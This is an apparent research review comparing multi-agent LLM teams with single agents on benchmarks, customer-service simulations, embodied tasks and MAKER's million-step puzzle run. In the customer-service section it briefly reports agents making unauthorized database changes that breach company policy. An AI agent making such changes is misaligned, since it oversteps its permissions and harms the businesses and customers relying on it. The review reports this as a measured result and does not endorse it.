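Debate easily beat voting at equal compute, so communication helped in that narrow sense, but random guessing would have scored 25 percent. The shared facts led most agents to the wrong candidate at first, and the agents rarely passed on all their private facts, so the discussion mainly confirmed the mistake. When an agent and its four teammates all named the wrong candidate, the agent changed its answer only 4.4 percent of the time, compared with 63 percent when the messages were irrelevant.

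One agent with all the evidence was right five times as often as the debaters and used about a thirtieth of the tokens. A team whose members hold different files should therefore put the relevant facts in one place if they fit. The experiment used an artificial task and a weak model, and larger models may share information better. However, a debating team of DeepSeek-R1 14B agents did no better in a smaller version of the test, scoring zero, while a single agent with all the evidence scored 100 percent.

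### Where teams used compute better

The best evidence for teams at equal compute is *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues, 2026). It tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions, with budgets of up to about 20 times the compute used for a single answer. It varied the number of samples, agents, rounds and layers, and compared the best result for each method.

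A single answer with step-by-step reasoning scored 64.3 percent. Self-consistency reached 68.7 percent with ten samples, debate 70.0 percent with four agents, and mixture-of-agents 71.4 percent with five proposers and four layers. Having one model repeatedly criticize and refine its own answer did worse than the single answer. Self-consistency stopped improving at about ten samples, while mixture-of-agents kept improving up to the largest set-up tested. The paper recommends self-consistency for budgets below about three times the compute of one answer.

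Debate scored 1.3 points higher than self-consistency, and mixture-of-agents scored 2.7 points higher. These advantages are small, and each score has a margin of error of about three points. Choosing the best of several set-ups on the same questions also favours methods with more settings to try. Wunderlich and colleagues argue that the overall pattern is more reliable than any single comparison, because mixture-of-agents also did well on a second benchmark.

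The study also grouped the questions by how often the model answered them correctly in 20 attempts. On questions it got right less than a quarter of the time, average accuracy rose from 8.4 percent with one answer to 17.4 percent with the largest budgets. On easy questions, it rose from 94.4 to 96.6 percent. The relative gain was largest on the hardest questions. These averages include every method, so the gain isn't specific to teams. No arrangement of the 8-billion-parameter version matched one answer from the larger model.

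### A test with simulated customers

The benchmarks discussed so far give an agent a task and no further input from a user. In October 2026, Yang and Shi tested the 45 percent rule in customer service, where a person supplies information gradually and may ask for things that company policy forbids. Another language model played the customer in airline, retail and telecom conversations. In the telecom tasks, the customer also had to perform steps on their own device.

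The experiment compared a single agent that handled the whole conversation with a team of three copies of the same model. In the team, an orchestrator planned and talked to the customer, a database agent looked things up and made changes, and a policy advisor answered questions about the rules. The team's token limit was four times what the single agent had needed for a fairly long conversation.

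Thirteen pairings of a model with an industry passed the basic technical checks. The team did worse in twelve and tied in the other. The weighted average loss was 28 points for the twelve pairings in the main analysis. In two pairings, the single agent was clearly below 45 percent, where the rule predicts a gain. GPT-5 nano completed 32.7 percent of telecom tasks alone and 19.3 percent as a team, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 34.0 percent alone and 12.0 percent as a team.

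About a third of the team's conversations ended because the team ran out of tokens, and these account for three quarters of the average loss. With the limit removed, the Gemini team matched the single agent but used 5.5 times as many tokens, while the GPT-5 nano team still lost by ten points. The division of labor was also meant to reduce unauthorized database changes, but single agents made them in 55 of 1,950 conversations and teams in 43, too small a difference to count as an improvement.

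A flaw in the team's design makes these results less general. The orchestrator never saw the definitions of the database tools, and the database agent carried out only a quarter of the orchestrator's orders for changes exactly as written. When Yang and Shi showed the orchestrator the definitions in a small trial, the database agent carried out 13 of 18 orders as written. They did not repeat the main experiment with this fix, so a better-designed team might have lost by less.

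A single agent that planned and reviewed each action in one conversation under the same token limit completed 36.0 percent of telecom tasks with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 27.3 percent with GPT-5 nano, well ahead of both teams. This suggests that the loss came from splitting the work rather than from planning, although the single agent also had the advantage of seeing the tool definitions.

A team clearly outperformed a single agent only when a different model played the customer. In that test, GPT-5 nano completed 37.3 percent of airline tasks alone and ten percentage points more as a team. This was one of many comparisons, so the change of customer may have had no real effect on the team's advantage.

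### Why the studies disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from what researchers count as compute. Wunderlich and colleagues estimate processing time, including the time to move the model's weights through memory. Under their formulas, writing a token with the 70-billion-parameter model takes about twelve times as long as reading one. Mixture-of-agents reads a lot between layers, so its compute estimate is low by this measure. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counts tokens read and written equally, which gives the same method a high estimate. Yang and Shi count only tokens the model writes, because in a pilot test their single agent read 57 tokens for each one it wrote. All three measures are valid, but they can rank the same two systems differently.

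The two MMLU-Pro experiments also differ in model size and mixture depth. Wunderlich and colleagues got their best result with a 70-billion-parameter model in a four-layer mixture, while Sajjadi Mohammadabadi used an 8-billion-parameter model in a two-layer mixture. A stronger model may be better at using other agents' answers without copying their mistakes.

The type of task probably matters more than either. Teams gained most on finance questions, which members can research in parallel. They lost most on crafting tasks and customer conversations, where each step depends on the one before. A long software project contains both kinds of work, so a benchmark's overall average can't predict whether a team will help with it.

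These studies also don't test very long tasks. The finance questions take an expert 15 to 30 minutes, and single agents in Kim and colleagues' study averaged about seven turns. Over hundreds of turns, separate contexts might become more useful, but there would also be more handovers. On the three-stage task in *Compositional Skill Execution*, teams succeeded half the time when members passed on a shortened history and every time when they passed on the full history.

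## Experiments with small models as team members

The equal-compute studies mostly built teams from models that could do much of the work alone. Other experiments used smaller or weaker models, some of which failed almost every task by themselves. These experiments come closest to testing whether many weak models can act as one competent agent.

### An 8B team against a 32B agent

Żywot and colleagues report the result most favorable to teams of small models. In their system, an orchestrator directs a web searcher, a coder and a file reader. They compared this team with single agents that use the same tools directly. All the models belong to the Qwen3 family, and the main ones have 8 billion (8B) and 32 billion (32B) parameters.

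The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the single agents and the team's orchestrator reason step by step. GAIA tests tool use, GPQA tests graduate-level science, and AIME tests competition maths. MuSiQue questions require facts from several documents, and HLE is Humanity's Last Exam.

| Set-up | GAIA | GPQA | AIME | MuSiQue | HLE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B alone, no tools | 8.5 | 50.0 | 36.7 | 6.0 | 1.5 |
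| 8B alone with tools | 21.8 | 45.5 | 40.0 | 13.0 | 3.0 |
| 8B team | 23.0 | 58.6 | 55.0 | 14.0 | 4.0 |
| 32B alone with tools | 23.0 | 60.1 | 45.0 | 15.0 | 6.5 |

The 8B team beat the 32B agent on AIME, which is impressive given the 8B model's size. The team also tied the 32B agent on GAIA, but this is less impressive because the 8B model alone answered 36 of the 165 questions correctly and the team answered 38. Without tools or step-by-step reasoning, the 8B model scored 4.8 percent. Adding tools raised its score to 15.2 percent, adding reasoning raised it to 21.8 percent, and the team structure added 1.2 points. Without reasoning, the team scored 12.7 percent, less than the 8B model's 15.2 percent with tools alone.

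On AIME the team's lead over the solo 8B model is much larger (33 of 60 problems solved, against 24), but the sub-agents did not contribute to it. Once the orchestrator could reason, it stopped calling them on these problems. The lead came from the team's memory, which holds a written analysis of the question and a record of the steps so far. Without that memory, the team's score fell from 55.0 to 36.7 percent, the same score the 8B model gets when it reasons without tools. The solo agents had no such memory, so the team's lead reflects a kind of note-taking that a single agent could also do.

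Something similar probably happened on GPQA. The reasoning orchestrator made only five tool calls on the whole set, and without the memory the team scored 50.5 percent. Tools lowered the solo 8B model's score on these questions, partly because a wrong search result sometimes replaced a correct answer the model would have given without searching.

Removing the web searcher cut the team's score from 23.0 to 13.3 percent on GAIA and from 14.0 to 4.0 percent on MuSiQue. But a single agent that did its own searching came within two questions of the team on both tests.

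The team's clearest advantage was its efficiency. A solo agent rereads its whole history before every action, while the orchestrator reads a short summary. The 8B team used at most 11,700 tokens per question on average, compared with 19,500 for the reasoning 8B agent, and it answered in about a third of the time.

All these scores are low in absolute terms. The team got more than three quarters of the GAIA questions and 86 percent of the MuSiQue questions wrong. The 8B model with tools was clearly below the competence floor on only one of the five tests, HLE, where it got 6 of 200 questions right alone and 8 as a team. The tasks were also short, since the team needed only two turns per question on average.

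### How weak the sub-agents can be

Żywot and colleagues also varied the size of the sub-agents on GAIA. When the 8B orchestrator used reasoning, the team scored 23.0 percent with 1.7B sub-agents, 23.0 percent with 8B and 23.6 percent with 32B. Without reasoning, the scores were 7.9, 12.7 and 13.3 percent, so the size of the sub-agents mattered more when the plan was poor.

Reasoning changed how the orchestrator handled one GAIA question, about what a character in an online video replies to "Isn't that hot?" Without reasoning, it called a nonexistent video-analysis tool 15 times until it ran out of turns, a failure that larger sub-agents would not have prevented. With reasoning, it recognized that the tool was missing and found the line with one web search.

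Żywot and colleagues conclude that the planner limits such teams more than the workers do. Their results support this with respect to reasoning, but a bigger planner didn't clearly help. When every member reasoned and the workers had 8B parameters, a 32B planner scored 21.2 percent and an 8B planner scored 24.8 percent, a difference of six questions that may be due to chance.

The 1.7B result is still good evidence that a team can use very weak models for small, well-defined jobs. Each sub-agent receives a short instruction and replies once, which a model can apparently do even if it would probably be hopeless at running a whole GAIA task. However, the orchestrator could do almost as well alone, so the experiment doesn't show that a team can manage without a capable model.

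### Skills that teamwork adds

An agent on a team has to do work that a solo agent doesn't, such as keeping to a message format or agreeing with the other agents on what a coordinate means. Small models often fail at this work.

Huang and colleagues found the simplest kind of failure using MASLab, which runs more than 20 published methods under the same conditions. One of these methods, AgentVerse, first asks a model to recruit a team by listing a set number of experts in a fixed format. With a 14B Qwen2.5 model, format errors caused 57 percent of AgentVerse's failures on MATH, 53 percent on MMLU-Pro and about 22 percent on GPQA. In these cases the team never produced a final answer.

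AgentVerse, which begins with a recruiting step, did much worse than the other methods on MMLU-Pro with the 7B and 14B models. Debate, which has no such step, did best overall across models from 7B to 72B. Huang and colleagues suggest that structured teamwork may need a minimum level of language ability. That seems right for AgentVerse as published, but format errors are among the easiest failures to fix, because a scaffold can reject a malformed list and prompt the model again, or accept a looser format.

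Misunderstandings between members are harder to fix. In *The Collaboration Gap*, Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on small mazes under three conditions. In the first, a model saw the whole maze and solved it alone. In the second, it worked alone from two copies of the map, each with about half the squares hidden, that together showed the whole maze. In the third, two instances of the model received one copy each and had to agree on every move. The second condition tests whether a model can combine the two maps, so any further drop in performance in the third comes from having to work with a partner.

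Almost every model did worse when paired with a copy of itself than when working alone. The loss was especially large for small models trained to imitate a bigger one, such as GPT-5 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Size didn't fully explain the results, because pairs of Grok 3 mini did better than pairs of the larger Grok 3.

In one exchange between two Grok 3 agents solving a maze, the first gave positions as row and column, and the second read them as column and row. The start (1,1) and the goal (5,5) are the same in either order, so the mistake wasn't obvious. Davidson and colleagues compared the opening messages of a stronger model, OpenAI's o3, and a weaker one, GPT-4.1 mini. o3 defined its coordinates, stated where the path started and asked for the squares it couldn't see. GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but didn't define a coordinate system. Across a large sample of conversations,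 pairs that established more common ground got further through the maze.

Davidson and colleagues chose mazes that most models could solve alone. The experiment therefore can't show a team outperforming its members, but it does show that models can do worse when they have to cooperate than when they work alone.

Cooperation sometimes requires agents to act differently from one another. In *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Riedl (2025) had groups of ten agents play a game in which each agent picks a whole number and the numbers must add up to a hidden total. The agents can't communicate or see each other's guesses, and after each round they learn only whether the sum was too high or too low.

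Suppose the hidden total is 47. If all ten agents guess 5, the sum is 50, which is too high. If they all drop to 4, the sum is 40, which is too low. They would reach 47 if seven guessed 5 and three guessed 4, but they can alternate between 50 and 40 forever unless some agents keep their guess while others change theirs.

Groups of Llama 3.1 8B found the total in 5.5 to 14 percent of games, depending on their instructions, while groups of Llama 3.1 70B found it in 53 to 61 percent. Riedl also simulated players that all search in the same mechanical way, and these succeeded only when the total happened to divide evenly by the size of the group. With ten players, that should happen for about one total in ten. The 8B groups therefore did roughly as well as players that do not coordinate.

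Riedl also gave each agent a personality and told it to consider what the others might guess. This raised the success rate from 53 to 61 percent for groups of 70B models but lowered it from 11 to 5.5 percent for groups of 8B models. Qwen3 235B, a much larger reasoning model, got stuck reasoning in circles when the feedback conflicted with its search, so Riedl added an instruction to repeat its last guess if it kept reconsidering.

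Riedl did not compare the groups with a solo player, who could find the total easily by halving the range each time. The game shows that small models can lack a skill that some teams need. They may still have the skills for ordinary subtasks, and an orchestrator may still be able to coordinate them by telling each one what to do.

### Weak pairs and stronger partners

A larger partner might help small models that struggle to work with each other. *Guided Collaboration in Heterogeneous LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Entropy-Based Understanding Assessment* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested pairs in which one model plans or proposes a solution and the other completes or checks it. The weak models were Qwen2.5 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B, which are very small even for this field. The table shows percentages for grade-school maths, short Python programs and a delivery-route puzzle. The route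 score measures how close a route comes to the best possible one.

| Pair | Maths | Programs | Routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.0 | 84.0 | 87.5 |
| Two GPT-4o | 74.0 | 74.0 | 78.5 |
| GPT-4o and Qwen | 46.0 | 20.0 | 66.8 |
| Claude and Qwen | 48.0 | 22.0 | 64.8 |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 48.0 | 50.0 | 62.8 |
| Claude and Llama | 38.0 | 54.0 | 65.5 |
| Two Qwen | 58.0 | 26.0 | 69.5 |
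| Two Llama | 46.0 | 54.0 | 69.2 |

The weak models often did no better with a strong partner than with a copy of themselves. Two copies of Qwen solved 58 percent of the maths problems, but Qwen guided by GPT-4o solved only 46 percent. Wang and colleagues blame a mismatch in ability, saying that the weak model ignores or misreads the strong model's long explanations.

That may be true, but the evidence is limited. The first two tests had only 50 problems each, so scores of 58 and 46 percent mean 29 and 23 problems solved, and the route puzzle had only 20 tasks. The set-up may also have lowered the strong models' scores. Two copies of GPT-4o solved 74 percent of the maths problems, while the best small model in the SLM-MUX experiment, working alone, scored 84 percent on the same benchmark.

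The study doesn't show whether any pair beat a weak model alone. Wang and colleagues describe a baseline in which a single agent works without guidance, but its scores in the table are identical to the mixed pairs' scores. The two Qwen models may have helped each other, or one of them may be able to solve 58 percent of the problems by itself.

Wang and colleagues then changed how the strong model helps the weak one. Their system looks for signs of confusion in the weak model's reply, such as hedging words and missing steps. The strong model makes only minor corrections if there are few signs, and breaks the problem into small steps if there are many. The system also stores successful solutions and shows the weak model three similar ones before each new problem. With this help, the Claude and Llama pair's score on maths rose from 38 to 78 percent. The average for the four mixed pairs rose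 from 45 to 69 percent on maths, but only from 36.5 to 46 percent on programs.

Most of that competence probably came from Claude and GPT-4o. In this system, the strong model breaks down the hard problems, checks each answer and has the weak model retry those that fail. Claude and Llama together still scored lower than two copies of Claude. The experiment shows that good guidance from a strong model can make a tiny model more useful, but a team of only tiny models would not have that guidance.

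Davidson and colleagues let a stronger model write the opening messages of a conversation about a maze, for between two and eight turns, and then replaced it with a weaker one. This closed much of the gap between weak and strong teams, probably because the stronger model had already settled the coordinates and the starting point. The weaker models could solve mazes but needed a shared way of describing them.

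Training might have the same effect without a larger model. The Puppeteer experiment trained only the orchestrator's choice of which agent acts next, and Wang and colleagues added guidance and stored examples. Neither study tested whether small models work together better after practicing as a team. Davidson and colleagues think developers should train models to collaborate, because current methods don't seem to teach it well.

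Such training could plausibly reduce format errors and misunderstandings. The competence floor would still matter, though, if the members lacked a skill that the task itself requires. To distinguish better communication from greater individual skill, researchers would have to test each member alone before and after training, since practice on the team's tasks may simply make every member better at them.

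### Whether more members help

Two or three members may be too few. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight agents. All the agents in a group run on the same model, but each has its own personality, beliefs and field of expertise. They speak in turn for three rounds, and each reads everything said so far. The first agent then gives the group's answer.

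Adding agents lowered accuracy on exam questions with Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Li and colleagues describe an inverted U for models of about 70B, in which accuracy rises with the first few agents and then falls. In one version of the test, Qwen2.5 72B scored 60.8 percent on abstract algebra with two agents, 72.5 with four and 64.7 with eight.

In that version, Li and colleagues padded the conversations with neutral filler to the same length for every group size. The rise and fall remained, so longer conversations can't be the only reason large groups do worse.

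Not all the results follow the inverted U. Llama 3.1 70B got 58.8 percent of the formal logic questions right alone and 25.5 percent in a group of eight. In philosophy it fell from 94.1 percent alone to 60.8 with four agents, then rose to 74.5 with eight. The test used only 17 questions per subject, repeated three times, so its estimate of the best group size for any one subject is unreliable. The decline with the small models is more believable because it was consistent.

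One transcript shows how a group can get an easy problem wrong. Three agents had to find which of the numbers 0 to 4 make x⁵ + 3x³ + x² + 2x divisible by five. The answer is 0 and 4. The agents correctly found that 0 works and 1 doesn't. For 2, one agent evaluated a different expression, and the others accepted the result. Nobody tried 3 or 4, and the group answered that only 0 works. A single agent could have checked all five numbers in a few lines.

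This kind of group has no vote, no checker and no one responsible for finishing the list. The results are therefore little evidence about small models that answer separately, as in SLM-MUX, where combining them brought modest gains. They suggest that conversation is a poor way to use additional copies of a small model. The debates among 8B agents in *PACE* support the same conclusion, because members rarely shared the facts that only they had.

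There is less evidence about very large groups. Li and colleagues describe an earlier design, MacNet, which limits how much each agent reads by passing information along a fixed network. MacNet's performance reportedly followed an S-shaped curve as the network grew to hundreds or thousands of agents, rising quickly for a while and then leveling off.

MacNet looked less impressive when Huang and colleagues tested it on ten benchmarks. It averaged 59.8 percent with Llama 3.3 70B and 59.5 percent with Qwen2.5 72B, while the same models working alone averaged 61.1 and 62.6 percent when told to reason step by step. Huang and colleagues did not vary the size of the network, so thousands of agents could still help. But their agents were also large models, and an S-shaped curve for capable models wouldn't show where the curve levels off for weak ones.

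### Small models in a simulated apartment

Most of these tests involve questions that a model can answer in a few turns. *MECoBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested longer tasks in a simulated apartment. The agents see the rooms through images and must carry between two and seven objects to the right places, holding at most two at a time. In the standard version, they start with a list of possible locations for each object.

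The comparison is fairer than most because a team gets the same total number of steps as a single agent. With 60 steps, each member of a pair gets 30. The team uses more tokens, however, because its members send each other messages. The table shows the percentage of the 96 tasks that two Qwen3-VL models completed. The version without locations allowed 80 steps.

| Agents | 8B | 32B | 8B, no locations | 32B, no locations |
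|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35.4 | 58.3 | 3.1 | 21.9 |
| 2 | 45.8 | 80.2 | 2.1 | 26.0 |
| 3 | 52.1 | 83.3 | 9.4 | 29.2 |
| 4 | 46.9 | 84.4 | 6.2 | 21.9 |
| 5 | 45.8 | 74.0 | not tested | not tested |

In the standard version, teamwork helped. Three 8B agents came fairly close to matching one 32B agent, and two 32B agents scored 22 points higher than one. The benefit depended on communication, as two 8B agents that couldn't send messages completed only 27.1 percent of the tasks, less than one agent did alone. Agents in larger groups began to interfere with each other, and with five 32B agents, several often tried to grab the same object.

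The 8B model completed a third of the tasks, so it is not below the floor, but its success depended heavily on the number of objects. Working alone, it completed 75 percent of the tasks with two objects and 7.7 percent of those with seven, which corresponds to one task out of 13. On the seven-object tasks, two agents also completed one, three completed two, four completed none and five completed one. Liu and colleagues describe the three-agent result, which is one more task than a single agent completed, as nearly doubling the success rate.

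Three agents did put more of the objects in place on these tasks, 77 percent compared with 47 percent for one agent. That partial progress would be useful in a household robot, but it may be of little use when a program has to compile or a proof has to be complete. With the 32B model, extra progress led to full success much more often. One agent completed 38.5 percent of the seven-object tasks, and four agents completed 75 percent.

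Liu and colleagues also restricted each agent to some of the rooms, so that a pair had to meet and hand objects over. Successful pairs completed tasks that neither agent could have completed alone, but only because a pair had access to more rooms than a single agent.

Model size also predicted teamwork poorly on the restricted tasks. Pairs of Qwen3-VL-8B completed 7.3 percent of them, while pairs of Qwen3.5-9B, a newer model from 2026, completed 61.5 percent. Pairs of InternVL3.5-241B, which is more than 20 times larger than either, completed 3.1 percent, although that model completed 83.3 percent of the standard tasks when working alone.

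A strong leader did not make up for weak workers here. When a stronger Qwen3-VL model directed weaker ones, the team's success rate was only slightly above the average of the rates for an all-weak and an all-strong team. Żywot and colleagues found almost no loss from using 1.7B sub-agents, but each only had to run one search or read one file. In the apartment, each worker has to interpret what it sees and carry out many actions, so it can fail at many points even with good instructions.

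### Teams whose members almost always fail

Without the list of locations, the apartment tasks directly test weak members, because the 8B model alone completed 3 of the 96 tasks. Teams of two completed 2, teams of three completed 9, and teams of four completed 6. The increase from 3 to 9 could be due to chance, and even teams of three failed more than 90 percent of the tasks.

Even if the 9 successes are real, they don't require an ability that the members lack. If every task were equally hard, a model that succeeds 3.1 percent of the time would succeed at least once in three independent attempts about 9.1 percent of the time. Three full attempts would use three times as many steps as the team did, so the team might have been more efficient. But Liu and colleagues did not run the repeated solo attempts that would show whether the team could solve tasks that a single model could not.

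Three other models each completed at most 2 of the 96 tasks alone without locations. As pairs, InternVL3.5-38B completed 7 tasks, up from 1, and InternVL3.5-241B completed 6, up from 2, while Llama 4 Scout fell from 2 to 0. Together with the 8B model, these models completed 8 tasks out of 384 alone (2 percent) and 15 as pairs (4 percent). Qwen3-VL-235B, which was also weak alone but better than these four, gained more than all four combined, going from 11 tasks to 26.

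The list of locations helped the 8B model far more than any number of teammates did. With the list, one agent completed 35.4 percent of the tasks, even though it had 20 fewer steps. Without it, the agent had to search the apartment by sight, which it did badly, and its copies were no better at it.

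## Very long tasks cut into single steps

In the simulated apartment, each agent had to get dozens of actions right, and small models rarely did when there were many objects to move. Researchers at Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin instead gave each agent a single action. Their paper, *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025), describes a system called MAKER that completed 1,048,575 moves of a puzzle this way without a mistake. MAKER ran on GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap model that does no extended reasoning before it answers.

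### One call for each move

The puzzle is the Towers of Hanoi. A stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom, stands on the first of three pegs. The player must move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks takes 2^D − 1 moves, so ten disks need 1,023 moves and twenty need 1,048,575. The leading models of 2025 could usually write out the whole solution for five or six disks, but failed every time with a few more.

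MAKER makes a new call to the model for every move. The prompt contains the rules, the previous move, the current position of the disks and a two-part strategy. If the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model should move that disk one peg clockwise. If it did, the model should make the only legal move that does not involve the smallest disk. The model replies with its move and the new position, and the scaffold copies both into the next prompt. The prompt omits all earlier moves, so it does not grow as the task proceeds.

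MAKER guards against mistakes by sampling answers for each move until one has three more votes than any other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

MAKER also discards replies that are badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, which Meyerson and colleagues call red-flagging. They had noticed that a confused model tends to write long replies. In one reply, the model overlooked that disk 2 was stuck under disk 1, so it found three legal moves where the strategy allowed only one. It then repeated the same reasoning until it reached a limit of 2,048 tokens.

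### How large a lead the vote needs

Suppose each reply is right with probability p, the replies are independent, and all the wrong ones give the same wrong answer. Take any sequence of votes that ends with the right answer k votes ahead. If it contains w wrong votes, it contains w + k right ones, so its probability is p^(w+k) × (1 − p)^w. Swapping every vote gives a sequence that ends with the wrong answer k votes ahead, and its probability is p^w × (1 − p)^(w+k). The original sequence is (p / (1 − p))^k times as likely as the swapped one, whatever w is. The right answer therefore wins with probability

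1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

A task of s steps succeeds only if every step does, so its chance of success is

p_full = (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)^(−s)

If the model is right 99 percent of the time and the task has a million steps, accepting the first reply at each step gives a chance of success with more than 4,000 zeros after the decimal point. Requiring an answer to lead by two votes before accepting it still almost guarantees failure. A lead of three gives about a 36 percent chance of success, and a lead of four gives about 99 percent with an average of only 4.1 replies per step. Each extra vote makes a mistake at each step about 99 times less likely, so a task 99 times as long needs a lead only one vote larger for about the same chance of success.

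The same formula shows when voting fails. If the model is right 45 percent of the time and otherwise always gives the same wrong answer, voting picks the right answer for a step 45 percent of the time when the required lead is one vote, 35 percent when it is three and 12 percent when it is ten. As in Condorcet's theorem, more votes make the result worse in this case. Voting can still work if the wrong votes are split among several answers.

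### The million-move run

Before the full run, Meyerson and colleagues tested models on randomly chosen moves with known answers. For some of these models, the table shows the error rate, the lead that would give a 95 percent chance of a perfect run, and the projected cost of that run.

| Model | Wrong replies (percent) | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 0.18 | 3 | $9,400 |
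| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.22 | 3 | $3,500 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.6 | 6 | $1,700 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.4 | 12 | $71,200 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 35.7 | 29 | $41,900 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100 | none is enough | none |

Llama 3.2 3B never gave a right answer, even for a single move when it was given the strategy, and voting can't fix that. GPT-4.1 nano was right 64 percent of the time, so in theory it could complete the puzzle for about twelve times the cost of GPT-4.1 mini. This projection assumes that GPT-4.1 nano is about equally reliable on every move. If it usually gives the same wrong answer on some moves, the run will probably fail at one of them.

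GPT-4.1 mini made about one mistake in 450 replies, so without voting it would typically have made a few hundred moves before its first error. When an answer needs a three-vote lead to win, the formula gives a 99 percent chance of a perfect run, and the actual run was perfect. The run would also have succeeded under a simpler rule in which the first answer to get three votes wins.

One move needed 18 votes. The right answer was to put disk 2 on disk 13. In some replies, the model read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end, took disk 14 to be at the top, and put disk 13 on it. These replies recorded the new position in two ways, which split their votes between two wrong answers and may have helped the right one win.

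Red-flagging helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which the first two replies were both wrong. If errors were independent, this should have happened once or twice in the whole run, but without red-flagging it happened much more often. Replies of more than about 700 tokens were wrong around 10 percent of the time, compared with roughly one in a thousand for shorter ones, but they were so rare that discarding them barely changed the average error rate.

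### Why each reply covers only one move

Suppose each reply had to contain m moves. Two replies would match only if they agreed on every move, and a reply would be entirely correct with probability p^m. If each move has a 99 percent chance of being right, a correct ten-move reply takes an average of 1.1 attempts, a hundred-move reply 2.7 and a thousand-move reply 23,000. The total cost is roughly proportional to 1 / p^(m − 1), so it grows exponentially with m.

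With single moves, the cost is approximately

(cost of one reply) × s × k / (2p − 1)

Because the lead k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, doubling the length of the task slightly more than doubles the cost.

These formulas alone don't rule out somewhat longer replies. At GPT-4.1 mini's error rate, getting a hundred correct moves in a row would take only about 1.25 replies on average. But the calculation treats p as constant, and in practice models make more mistakes as their context fills up.

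### Execution and insight

Meyerson and colleagues did much of the work before the first call. They supplied the strategy, decided that a step was one move, and chose a compact notation for the position. They knew in advance how many steps there would be, and they set the size of the lead by comparing replies with known answers. They also wrote the code that checks that each of the 20 disks appears exactly once and rejects replies that fail.

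The models could have done most of this themselves. When Meyerson and colleagues asked models for a strategy, they most often suggested the one given in the experiment's prompt. A short computer program can also solve the puzzle, as the paper acknowledges, so a single agent that can run code wouldn't need a million calls. Meyerson and colleagues call their result a "multi-agent advantage", but by a single agent they mean one that writes the whole solution in one long response without tools.

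MAKER's developers distinguish insight (coming up with ideas and plans) from execution (carrying them out), and MAKER tests only execution. The lab's own announcement, Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), describes the achievement as flawless execution of "a known plan" and names planning and idea generation as the next step.

In MAKER, the strategy leaves exactly one right answer at every step, so the model never has to choose a goal, compare plans or notice that a plan has failed. The run shows that a task's length alone is no barrier when a model can do every step reliably. It is the clearest evidence so far that a team can make fewer mistakes on steps its members can already do, but it doesn't show that a million calls to GPT-4.1 mini could manage a project that the model doesn't know how to approach.

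In a database migration, by contrast, nobody can write a two-line rule that picks out the one correct next edit. Several edits may be acceptable, so if votes must match exactly, they would be split among those edits. A bad design choice may also look fine until hundreds of edits later, after the votes on those edits have been counted.

### Steps that a model usually gets wrong

MAKER's vote also needs the right answer to be the most common one at every step. *LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) tested the same kind of voting on a puzzle where this condition fails. In Checkers Jumping, n red and n blue checkers stand in a row with an empty cell between the colors, and the two colors must swap places by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, so a puzzle with 13 checkers on each side needs only 195. The prompt again contained a winning strategy, each call made one move, and an answer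 needed a lead of three votes.

OpenAI's o4-mini solved the puzzle 76 percent of the time with 11 checkers on each side, 16 percent with 12 and never with 13. It was almost always right on most moves, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, so voting tended to select the wrong move. GPT-5.2 solved 96 percent of puzzles with 16 checkers on each side and none with 15, which suggests that the failures came from particular positions rather than the number of moves.

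In most of its errors, o4-mini picked the right move but left out a checker when it wrote down the new position, which contained a long row of identical letters. GPT-5.2 sometimes added a checker. Positions in the Towers of Hanoi are easier to copy because every disk has its own number.

Pushkin and Abbé's remedy, called LEAD, first collects several independent answers and accepts the answer if they all agree. If they don't, the model writes out the next eight moves, starting both from the current position and from the one before it, and the method chooses the current move by a vote among these longer replies. Starting one position earlier can help because a model sometimes gets a hard step right when it reaches it from an earlier position. With this method, o4-mini solved 76 percent of the puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, but it used nearly five times as many tokens as with plain voting.

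The results on the two puzzles therefore suggest different step sizes. The model generally did better making one move per call than making as many as it could, but if a step is too small, the model lacks the context it needs to correct itself.

Pushkin and Abbé doubt that red-flagging would solve the problem, because a model can be consistently wrong without showing signs of confusion. That is a fair objection to MAKER in general, but their comparison didn't include red-flagging, which might have caught these particular errors. MAKER rejects any position with a missing disk, and a similar check could reject a board with a missing checker. Pushkin and Abbé also suggest numbering the checkers, but they didn't test this. Either fix would require a person to notice the problem and redesign the step.

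Different models had trouble with different moves, so a mixed team might get past more of them. Pushkin and Abbé didn't test this either.

### Factored cognition and the human relay

The idea of solving hard problems by splitting them into many small, separate parts is older than MAKER. *Supervising Strong Learners by Amplifying Weak Experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed using it to build capable AI systems that people can trust. A person answers a hard question by handing parts of it to several copies of a model. Developers then train a new model to imitate the answers that the person and the copies produce together, and repeat the process with the new model. This can produce a very capable system only if people can split hard questions into small parts that someone can answer without knowing the rest, an assumption known as factored cognition.

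*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) describes an early test of this assumption with people. In the autumn of 2018, 103 programmers volunteered to work on problems from Project Euler, a collection of maths puzzles that require writing a program. A player working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve one of these problems. In the test, each player had ten minutes, then left their notes and code for the next player, who had never seen the work.

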